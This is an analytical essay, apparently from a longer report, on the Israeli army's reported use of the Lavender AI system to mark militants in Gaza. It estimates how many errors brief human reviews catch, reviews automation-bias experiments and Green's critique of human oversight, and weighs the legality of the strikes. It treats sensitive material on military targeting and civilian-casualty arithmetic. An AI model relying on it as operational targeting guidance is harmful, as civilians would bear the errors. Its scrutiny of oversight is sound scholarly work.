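| 0.5 | 1,850 | 1,850 | 94.7% |

Reviewing the whole list takes about 206 hours at B.'s pace, so if *f* is 0.1, officers remove one woman for every 33 minutes of work. That is little effort to keep 370 women and the people living with them from being bombed, so B. was slightly too harsh when he said that he added no value. But the check would leave nine out of ten mistakes on the list, however carefully officers listened for a male voice.

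The true value of *f* could be very low. Wolf points out that being female can greatly lower the probability of membership that a model assigns to a person, from 90% to 0.1% in his example. Software built that way would mark hardly any women. The officers' rule suggests that some women appeared on the list, but B. did not say how many he rejected.

Wolf distinguishes two ways a reviewer can find mistakes. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the data behind a recommendation and asks whether it makes sense. The reviewer can also check a feature that the software has not used, such as the person's sex, as B. did. This second kind of check can be so fast because the reviewer does not need to understand the model, but it finds only the mistakes that the extra feature exposes.

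### Five different mistakes

A strike can go wrong even when the software has correctly identified a militant. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility when people work with AI in the military, describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The analysts found twelve ways such harm came about and grouped them under misidentification and collateral damage. Abraham's sources reported mistakes of both kinds, and each kind takes different information to detect. The amounts of work below are rough estimates.

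| Mistake | Information needed | Work needed | Could a check for sex catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person: the file confuses two people | Identity number, date of birth, relatives, photograph | Minutes if the records agree | Only if the person marked is a woman |
| Wrong status: the person is not a militant | Evidence of the person's current role, from a source other than the model | Minutes to hours; longer if staff must find a new source | Only if the person is a woman |
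| Phone passed to someone else | Recent calls and an older recording of the target | Minutes, once there is a call to compare | Only if the new user is a woman |
| Target no longer at home | The target's location just before the bombing | Watching the house until the weapon's release | No |
| Wrong count of civilians | Who is in the building at that time | Often hours of watching, or calls to residents | No |

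Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked residents who had the same name and nickname as a militant. An identity number might settle such a case quickly. A photograph can also help, for instance through facial recognition. But according to an article for the Lieber Institute, poor lighting, movement and awkward camera angles make false matches more likely and are common in Gaza.

A mistake about status is harder to resolve, because the file may accurately describe the right man without showing that he is a fighter. Lavender reportedly marked police, civil defence workers, and relatives of militants, whose calls resembled the militants' own. One source asked whether a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left the organisation, should count as an operative. Without a clear definition of an operative, an analyst could spend five hours on such a man and still not know.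 The analyst would also need evidence from outside the model, since rereading the same phone records might only repeat the software's mistake.

B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones. A militant might give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. Another source said people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war and might hand one to a friend or a wife. An officer listening for a male voice would notice if the wife answered, but would approve the target if a brother did.

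B.'s remark may imply a limit on how much the check could achieve. If phones passed between men caused more than half of all the mistakes, *f* was below 0.5 and precision after the check was below 94.7%. But B. may have been counting only the mistakes that got past the check, which would naturally involve men.

It is also unclear whether the 10% error rate included these cases. Wolf separates classifying someone as a militant from identifying and locating that person later, and the sample reportedly tested only the classification. If so, errors in identifying and locating people would add to the 10%. For example, if 90% of the people the software marked were militants and the army found the right person at the right house 90% of the time, 81% of the strikes would hit a militant, assuming the two kinds of mistake were unrelated.

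An officer who confirmed a target's identity in the morning could not know where he would sleep that night, however long the confirmation took. One man had moved by the time the air force bombed his building, seven hours after the alert. Human Rights Watch says that phone-location tools are not accurate enough for military decisions, especially after the heavy damage to Gaza's communications networks. To catch this kind of error, someone would have had to check the target's location again shortly before the strike, preferably using more than his phone's signal.

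The number of civilians in the house changes in the same way, and an estimate based on evacuation rates cannot show who is there on a particular night. A drone crew might spot a family arriving but could easily miss people already indoors. *Bad, mad, and cooked* suggests that AI could help by alerting operators to civilians who are only passing through an area. Such alerts would give the reviewer new information about the strike instead of another name to approve.

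### Whether review time is a good measure

The time one officer spends on a target is a poor measure of how carefully an army has examined it. Suppose a team has spent weeks on a Hamas commander and has found two informants, a recent photograph and recordings of his voice. The last officer to open the file may need only 20 seconds to confirm that everything is there.

Targeting decisions made in under a minute are not unique to Israel. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a newsletter article by benvanroo, reports that a senior American targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with Maven, a US military AI system, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The article argues that Maven entered a profession that had spent forty years building legal and review procedures, and describes structured steps for nomination, legal review and approval.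 These figures do not show how accurate the American decisions were, or whether the officer was checking identities or only moving prepared files forward.

Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article, adds that targeting staff work in teams that combine intelligence and operations. He preferred commanders and staff who knew the law well enough to raise problems themselves. On this view, training and cooperation can prevent mistakes without adding time to the final review. Elliott agrees that some situations call for a quick decision, but asks whether anyone did a second round of analysis after the software produced a name.

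The software's error rate also matters. If a model is wrong 1% of the time when it marks someone as a militant, an unreviewed list will contain one civilian in every hundred names. If it is wrong 10% of the time, and careful reviewers catch half of its mistakes without rejecting any militants, about 5% of the remaining names will still be civilians. Wolf therefore argues that armies should take precautions when they choose the model's features and cut-offs, rather than relying only on the person who approves each target.

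These are good reasons not to treat 20 seconds as proof of carelessness. They are a weaker defense of the practice B. described, because in B.'s account software and a sample check had replaced the long preparation when the target was a junior militant. A thorough second approval, which the IDF says its rules require, would make B.'s speed matter much less. Sylvia assumed in RUSI's first commentary that commanders would want several people to cross-check a recommendation, but noted that this would use up some of the time the software saved.

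The information B. had probably mattered more than the time he spent on it. He would have learned no more about a man's status by listening for a male voice for five minutes than he did in 20 seconds. But an officer could have rejected a name almost at once if he had seen a summary showing that only the model linked the man to Hamas, or that nobody had confirmed since the war began who was using his phone. Somebody would have had to prepare that summary beforehand.

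Wolf calls the share of the software's mistakes that a reviewer catches the detection rate. For the check that B. described, this rate is *f*, the proportion of the people wrongly marked as targets who were women. An army could measure the detection rate for any kind of review by mixing the files of known civilians into the officers' queue, without telling them which ones, and counting how many they reject. It would have to remove those files before anyone could act on them. Repeating the test with five-minute reviews would show how many more of the civilians officers caught, if any, and whether the extra time was worthwhile.

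## Why would officers approve a machine's recommendation so quickly?

Officers may have approved Lavender's names in seconds because they trusted the software too much, or because their commanders wanted speed and had already accepted that some names would be wrong. Most of the testimony fits the second explanation better. Experiments have found that people often follow bad advice from machines, which may help explain why officers went along with such a cursory check. But none of the main experiments tested reviewers whose commander set the pace.

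One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation, which fatigue and time pressure could make worse. If it was the cause, officers were free to look into a name but usually didn't. Their habits would have varied with training and temperament, and their checks would have become shorter as they came to trust the software or as a shift went on. A commander who found out how short the checks were would have told them to slow down.

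If quick approval was policy, somebody decided that hitting more suspected militants sooner justified a known share of wrong targets. Officers should then have been told, in writing or in person, how little checking was enough. Those in the same unit would have checked targets in much the same way, and the checks would have stayed short even on quiet days. Commanders would have been rationing officers' attention, so more valuable targets would have received more of it.

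In RUSI's July 2024 commentary, Sylvia suggested that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue had all probably contributed to hurried reviews. Sylvia still concluded that people's choices were to blame for any failure of accuracy, since technology could change only the speed or scale of the campaign.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, an academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as their own country's or an enemy's, using a guide to the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. The researchers then showed most of them a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and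 let them change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the risk when the AI was wrong was roughly twice as high. In a statistical model limited to the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated risk was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

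Training may be part of the reason. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. The gap in how readily the two groups changed their answers remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not tell whether military training, lessons about AI or something else about the cadets had caused it.

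The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. That is sensible, but it also shows how much reviewers' trust in a system can depend on what they hear about it. Even careful officers in Gaza might have checked targets less closely after hearing that a sample check had found Lavender 90% accurate.

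Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the 1,592 rounds counted for the public are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice that 702 people would have played.

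The aircraft task came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 members of the public were part of that sample. Overall, people changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. People seemed to become more trusting with a little familiarity and more careful with greater knowledge. If soldiers behave the same way, a brief introduction to a new system could make them more likely to follow its mistakes than no introduction would.

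Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the low-ranking personnel who would identify aircraft in a real war. The cadets' results weaken that argument and make it harder to generalize to soldiers from other experiments on civilians, including the one with the most alarming results.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone campaign for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the decision seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change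 their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants deferred this often even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. They were also under no time pressure, since the photograph stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. More time would have helped little, because the symbol was gone and they had nothing left to check. Those who changed their minds had been less confident in their first answer (about 50 out of 100) than those who did not (about 66).

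Participants in the aircraft experiments could usually see the features that settled the answer, and this ability to check probably explains much of the difference in rates. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, but they suggest that people defer most when they have no evidence of their own. An officer who heard only a man's voice was in a similar position, because a voice doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Unlike Holbrook's participants, though, the officer could probably have opened the evidence behind the name.

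Military participants don't always trust a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, people who received advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. One called the system "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. Lavender's reported output was intelligence about who belonged to an armed group, so an officer might accept its identification of a person even if he would reject a computer's advice on whether killing that person is right. People are also unlikely to describe themselves as following anything blindly, so these written comments are weaker evidence than the behavior of Holbrook's participants.

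### From the laboratory to an intelligence unit

These percentages can't be used to estimate how often Israeli officers approved a wrong name, because advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas Lavender was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more mistakes when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who had seen mostly good recommendations might therefore be less alert to a bad one than a student who saw bad advice in about half the rounds.

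Participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but B. received a name that the software had already marked. He had no earlier judgment to defend, which could have made it easier for him to agree.

The drone experiment closely resembled the reported practice in that people in both lacked the feedback they needed to learn when to distrust the machine. Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether they had been right, and the officers said the army did not check whether junior targets had died.

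Stress could make operators rely on a machine more or less. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the airliner down, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2003 failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both machine and human failures, including the operators' habit, established by their organisation, of leaving the system on its automated settings.

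The experiments leave out that kind of organisational influence. The cadets took a survey for a little course credit, and Holbrook's participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. None had a superior who wanted more targets, colleagues who worked faster, or friends who had died on 7 October. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams to test what happens when standing procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would hold senior commanders responsible for the resulting mistakes, even if the operators showed no automation bias.

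### Which explanation fits the testimony

The officers' accounts contain support for both explanations, but the most specific claims concern decisions made above them.

| Testimony | Deference by officers | Policy of commanders |
|---|---|---|
| B. and others stopped checking for mistakes when Lavender seemed right most of the time | Fits well | Fits if nobody required them to continue |
| The army approved Lavender's lists after a sample check | Does not explain it | Fits well |
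| Officers had to check only that a junior target was male | Does not explain it | Fits well |
| Officers took more care over the identity of senior commanders | Explains it only in part | Fits well |
| The required corroboration fell from two pieces of intelligence to one | Does not explain it | Fits well |
| Some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration | Fits well | Fits only if their unit had looser orders |
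| Targeting staff felt judged by how many targets they produced | Fits, as a source of pressure | Fits, as an incentive |

Automation bias is an odd description of what B. did. In the experiments, people judged an aircraft or a photograph for themselves and then gave the machine's opinion too much weight. B. did not judge whether a target was a militant. By his account, the army required him only to check the target's sex, which he could do well in 20 seconds and may have got right every time.

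Time pressure on B. himself does not explain the short check very well either, since a day's checks would have filled only a small part of a shift. He may have had many other duties, and the officers described pressure from their superiors for more targets. But if he had been free to investigate and was merely overwhelmed, he should have been able to look longer at some names on slower days, and he mentioned no such days.

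The pressure may have been greater across the campaign as a whole. The Conversation relayed a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence official said it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target in Gaza. Earlier staffing calculations suggest that the army could have spent a few minutes on each name, so the official may have meant a much fuller review. An army that finds a full review impossible can still slow down, shorten its list or add reviewers, so continuing at the same speed with less review is a choice.

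Yossi Sariel's complaint about a human "bottleneck", which Abraham quoted, also fits the policy explanation, but wanting faster decisions is not the same as ordering officers to make them in seconds.

Kahn and colleagues also favor policy as the explanation. In a footnote, they write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. They cite only The Washington Post's investigation for this. The Post's longer estimate is a reason to doubt that every check took seconds, but one of its sources also described the male-only check. The footnote's claim about accepted confidence levels has better support than its claim that the early reports were probably incorrect.

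A commander could accept a known error rate without anyone being biased. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a common standard in automation research, that trust should match a system's actual reliability. If Lavender was right about nine names in ten, an officer who expected that accuracy met the standard. The mistakes would still have put thousands of civilians on the list. Psychologists could establish whether the officer's estimate was accurate, but that would not settle whether a one-in-ten risk of bombing the wrong person's home was acceptable.

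The IDF says its binding rules require an independent examination and a second approval. If those rules were in force in October 2023 and the officers are telling the truth, quick approval was a lapse by individuals or units rather than policy, as the deference explanation predicts. Denying that the practice was policy leaves open the possibility that IDF officers ignored the rules, which would raise questions about supervision. The practice may also never have happened as described.

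Computer logs might help distinguish between the two explanations. If officers gradually came to trust the software, their checks should have become shorter over several weeks, at different rates for different people. Most checks should have become shorter at once if an order changed the practice, around the date in October when the sources said the army approved the lists. A gradual decline followed by a sudden drop would suggest that commanders formally approved a practice their officers had already begun.

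### Time, explanations and independent judgment

Some of the better recent evidence on whether more time helps comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

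The AI made the pathologists more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases, a pathologist who had been right when working alone accepted wrong advice from it. Time pressure made these errors larger, though not more frequent, because pathologists moved further towards the AI's figure when they were rushed. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

Removing the time limit would therefore have reduced the damage from wrong advice but would not have stopped the experts from accepting it. The study was small and covered one medical task. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied less. An estimate can be slightly wrong, but approving a target is a yes-or-no decision, so a reviewer who leans a little further towards the machine's recommendation may make the wrong decision.

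Written explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching situations with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was incorrect, tutors erred 66% of the time and the public about 76%. Adding a written explanation significantly increased over-reliance on the AI, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. With written reasoning alone, tutors were no longer significantly better than the public at resisting bad suggestions, so the reasoning seems to have cancelled much of the benefit of their expertise.

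A 2021 experiment, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also summarises, similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations can reduce blind acceptance if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

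A paragraph explaining why a suspected militant's contacts looked suspicious might simply persuade the officer. A link to a recording of a specific call, with the date and the reason for thinking the suspect was speaking, would give the officer evidence to check. Neither would help much if the officer weren't required to look at it.

The most promising remedy is to hide the machine's answer from the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. When people saw the model's leading answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but did not meaningfully improve on the rest. They adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so seeing them made human judgment less useful where it was most needed. This pattern did not appear when the researchers instead gave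 people smaller parts of a problem and hid the model's answers.

A weaker version lets reviewers see the recommendation only after they have thought about the case. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced excessive trust when people planned healthy meals. Their own results suggest this may not be enough, because participants in the drone simulation also committed to an answer first, and most changed it when the robot disagreed.

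An intelligence unit could go further by asking one analyst to identify who had used a phone that week and another to determine its owner's role in Hamas, without telling either that Lavender had marked him. A third person would then compare their answers with the software's output. This would take more people and probably much longer than 20 seconds. It would help only if commanders let the analysts' answers stop a strike and treated disagreement as useful information instead of a delay.

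### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argued that the evidence suggests they cannot, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and when to override it.

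Green therefore argued that if the reviewer cannot catch the mistakes, having one gives the public a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt faulty or controversial software without fixing it, and they and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm. The person who clicked last may take the blame for a system that somebody else chose. Green later told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). This difficulty applies well beyond government.

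B.'s description of himself as a stamp of approval is close to what Green had warned about. The IDF's defence also relies heavily on a person making the decision, but the IDF has published nothing about how many wrong names such people rejected. Green's argument fits less well inside the army, where commanders reportedly adopted Lavender's lists because of the sample check. This suggests that they trusted the software's measured accuracy and did not rely on B. to catch its mistakes. Human approval may have done more to make the system acceptable to outsiders than to the commanders who used it.

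The newer experiments partly answer Green's first criticism. In Kahn and colleagues' study, which does not cite Green, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Rosbach's pathologists worked better with an AI than without one. Reviewers' performance evidently depends on their skill and on what they can see. Green could reply that both groups were well suited to their task, and that a rule requiring "a human" does not ensure that the reviewer has the necessary skill or evidence.

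Even a poor check can also be defended because it catches some mistakes. In the earlier example of a list of 37,000 names with 3,700 mistakes, if one mistake in ten was a woman, rejecting every woman would save 370 women and leave 3,330 civilian men on the list. If the army would have used the list anyway, the check would save those women and do no harm. If the army used the list only because an officer would approve each name, the requirement would have helped put all 3,700 people in danger and then saved only 370 of them. No published evidence shows what the army would have done without the requirement.

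Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review and approve that case through democratic institutions before the agency goes ahead. An army could produce the evidence in secret, for instance by testing its reviewers with planted files. Public review is much harder to reconcile with intelligence work, because an enemy might learn from the evidence how to stay off the list. A parliamentary committee that meets in private might be the closest substitute, though it would reassure the public only indirectly.

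## Would so short a check be lawful?

The laws of war set no minimum time for reviewing a target, so a 20-second check could be lawful if other people established before the bombing that the target was a militant. If B.'s check for a male voice was the only human review of a man's identity, as the six officers said, the army very probably broke its duty to verify targets. Proving that a particular person committed a crime would take much more evidence.

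### The rules that bind Israel

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilians. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 51 contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

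More than 170 states have joined the protocol. Israel has not, but customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, still binds it. Israel accepts that distinction, proportionality and precautions are customary duties, but not that every article of the protocol reflects customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) numbered the customary rules in a 2005 study, which lawyers often cite alongside the treaty.

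| Duty | Additional Protocol I | ICRC customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | Articles 48, 51(2) and 52 | 1 and 7 |
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Article 50(1) | No separate rule; discussed under 6 |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
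| Do not attack if civilian harm would be excessive | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 |
| Cancel an attack if the target proves to be civilian | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |

Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary law, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The presumption of civilian status is less settled. The ICRC study concluded that attackers cannot automatically attack anyone who looks dubious and must carefully assess whether they have enough evidence. Britain, which has joined the protocol, declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after that assessment.

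Israel's Supreme Court held in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army bears a heavy burden of proof and needs thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities. When in doubt, the army must verify carefully before attacking. The judgment also requires an independent investigation afterwards into whether the army identified the right person. Such an investigation would be difficult if, as the officers said, the army had stopped checking whether junior targets had died.

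Neither the treaty nor the judgment sets a minimum time for carrying out these duties. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders must ensure there is enough time to verify an algorithm's recommendations. How much time is enough depends on the evidence already in the file.

### Whether a militant at home is a lawful target

Some lawyers would object to the strikes on homes even if the army had identified every man correctly. In Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer point out that combatant status exists only in international armed conflicts. Israel does not regard its war with Hamas as one, because Hamas does not represent a state. They argue that without combatant status, a Hamas member is a civilian whom the army may attack only while he is taking part in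 hostilities, not while he is asleep at home.

The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. The ICRC takes a narrower view, accepting that armies may attack members at any time if their continuous function is to fight. The 2006 judgment reached a similar result while treating militants as civilians. It held that somebody who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them does not regain protection during the rests. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also accepts that the laws of war permit attacks on valid targets, such as commanders, at home.

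Wiese and Langer's objection is therefore a minority reading when the man is a regular fighter. It is stronger for someone whose link to Hamas's armed wing was occasional or had ended. It has little to do with how long the check takes, since an hour's review would not make a sleeping civilian a lawful target.

Civil defence workers and ministry employees are civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Wolf calls the decision about which groups an army may attack "legal qualification", and thinks people probably made it without help from Lavender. If the team that trained the software counted such workers as Hamas operatives, it blurred that decision before any officer saw a name. The officer reviewing the name could correct the mistake only by finding out the man's job.

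### Does a 10% error rate leave doubt?

None of the rules states how sure an attacker must be. Certainty cannot be the standard, because few attacks on fighters without uniforms would meet it. But if an officer knows only that Lavender marked a man and that a sample of its selections was 90% accurate, the officer's best estimate is a one-in-ten chance that the man is not a militant.

A defender of the practice could answer that the 10% error rate applies to the list as a whole, not to any particular man on it. Armies have always acted on informants and intercepted calls, usually without knowing how often these mislead them. The defender could add that it would be strange for the law to treat an army more harshly because it measured its errors when others had not.

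The problem with this defence is that the officers reportedly had no duty to look for anything about the particular man. An informant's report contains details that an analyst can test, but an officer who approves a name without opening the file knows only the list's average reliability. That average hides the difference between a man who barely passed the cut-off and one who scored near 100. An officer who read both files might have found almost no doubt about one man and a great deal about the other.

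An attacker must also verify the target before applying the presumption, first doing what is feasible to reduce the doubt and then deciding whether too much remains. On the British reading, an army might defend a 10% doubt that remained after a thorough examination, but this would be much harder if an officer could have reduced the doubt by opening a file. B.'s check reduced the doubt only by ruling out women.

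Human Rights Watch objects to rating a whole population, whatever the error rate. It compares Lavender to predictive policing, in which the authorities analyse people whom nobody suspects of a crime. It argues that in war such ratings create a presumption that people are targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians. This is a strong objection if a high score was enough for an attack. But if analysts used the score only to decide whom to investigate, the presumption of civilian status still protected each person until an analyst found other evidence.

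### What was feasible at the chosen pace

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf explains that this makes the duty to verify unusual, because a state may omit a precaution that would burden its military too heavily, but can never use such a burden to justify deliberately attacking civilians. The burdens can include slower operations, the need for extra staff, greater danger to the state's own troops and the escape of militants. Wolf weighs them against the number of civilians the precaution would save. Even if a precaution is not feasible, the attack must still meet the basic requirements of distinction and proportionality.

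B.'s routine can serve as a rough test. If he checked 50 names a day, the work took about 17 minutes. Spending five minutes on each name would have taken a little over four hours. At 90% accuracy, about five of the 50 men were not militants. If the longer check had caught two of them, which is an assumption, the army would have spent just under two extra hours of an officer's time for each mistaken strike it avoided. That amount of time seems small compared with the harm of destroying a family home.

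Longer checks may have been a greater military burden than they appear. B. may have had other urgent work, and the files may have lacked the evidence needed to settle a man's status. A delay of days could also have let militants leave home and join their units underground. These reasons would justify a short check on some targets. They are less convincing as grounds for a general rule on junior militants, particularly before Israeli ground forces entered Gaza, because most of those men posed no immediate threat to troops.

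Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that an army cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If commanders choose an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, they remain responsible for the precautions they no longer have time to take. The briefing says feasibility depends on the circumstances but is "not infinitely elastic". It cites the reported 20-second checks as an example of people relying on a system's output instead of their own judgment.

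However, commanders choose the pace of almost every offensive, and speed can bring a military advantage. Article 57 does not expressly exclude time pressure that commanders create themselves. A more cautious version of Human Rights Watch's argument would let a commander count lost speed as a military disadvantage of verification, but would require the commander to name the benefit of speed, such as killing an anti-tank crew before troops reached its street. The wish to strike more names on a list would not be enough, since any army could then lower its duty to verify by lengthening the list.

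### A standing allowance of civilian deaths

The proportionality test compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. The reported limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant capped the harm but left out the advantage. Killing a man who was about to fire rockets brings a larger advantage than killing a new recruit with no weapon. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians might be defensible in the first case and clearly excessive in the second, though many lawyers would dispute that it was defensible even in the first.

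A limit can still be lawful if it is only a ceiling and commanders weigh each case below it, as the IDF says they must. An army that follows such a rule is more careful than the law requires, because it adds a second approval for the worst cases. The officers said nobody weighed individual cases for junior targets. If so, the ceiling was treated as permission, and no one made the comparison that Article 51 requires.

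Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott, pointed out that armies adopt the formal collateral damage estimate as policy and that not every attack needs one. This helps the IDF, because failing to carry out the estimate does not by itself show that an attack was unlawful. But the commander must still form some reasonable expectation of who will die. Halving a building's pre-war population because half the neighbourhood has left is a poor basis for that expectation, since families tend to leave or stay together.

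Weak verification also affects proportionality. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on men from a list that is 90% accurate, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, as expected. Ninety of the strikes would kill a militant each, along with 1,350 bystanders in total. The other ten would kill ten men who were not militants and 150 bystanders, with no military advantage. A perfect identity check would prevent those 160 deaths but not the other 1,350, whose lawfulness would depend on whether 15 expected civilian deaths were proportionate to the military advantage of killing one militant.

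The law applies to each attack separately, so a destructive campaign can look lawful if the file for each attack appears to be in order. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. This criticism holds only if officers did not weigh each attack properly. If they had, the decisions would have been defensible in fact, and critics would have to object to the rules or to the aims of the war.

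### Whether the software or its use is at fault

Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak reach the firmest conclusion. They published a paper, *Automating civilian harm*, in June 2026 and discussed it in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. According to the interview's introduction, they found systematic violations of international law, a finding that places the fault in the system and not just in careless officers. They also demand the immediate shutdown of such systems, according to the introduction to the German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* ("Automated death lists", 2026).

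Their account of the scoring helps explain why they object to the system itself. Woodcock says that everyone who scores above the threshold becomes a target. The system thus uses resemblance to known militants to decide a legal status that depends on what a person does. Its opacity makes this worse, because an officer who cannot see what a score is based on cannot tell whether it is flawed. The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) includes Woodcock's description of such a flaw, in a program that seemed good at telling wolves from dogs in photographs until people noticed that it was relying on the snow behind the wolves.

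Woodcock also places Lavender early in the process, with its results passing through other systems before an attack. That gives people a chance to verify a name. If they did so properly, a score could be a lawful reason to investigate someone, even if never a lawful reason to kill him. A flawed score would then only waste an analyst's time. Woodcock and Rehak's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the reports that verification did not happen.

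*AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026) goes further and calls civilian harm the actual goal of such systems. But commanders can accept a great deal of civilian harm without having built the software to cause it, and the officers' testimony does not fit Rehak's claim well. B. strongly criticized the killing but believed that Lavender mostly found militants. An army that wanted only to harm civilians would also have had little reason to test a sample for accuracy.

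Other scholars think such tools can be lawful, and even helpful. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises proponents' argument that AI could reduce human error and limit civilian harm, but says this is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. Wolf quotes the law professor Michael Schmitt's observation that an analyst could do the same work by hand, only more slowly and less comprehensively. If a person may lawfully infer membership from phone records, it is not obvious why using software to help would be unlawful.

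Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan apply this reasoning to Israel and look at the whole process, including the later reviews that they say follow a recommendation. Their approach is the best legal answer to the 20-second claim, because Article 57 does not require one person to do all the verifying.

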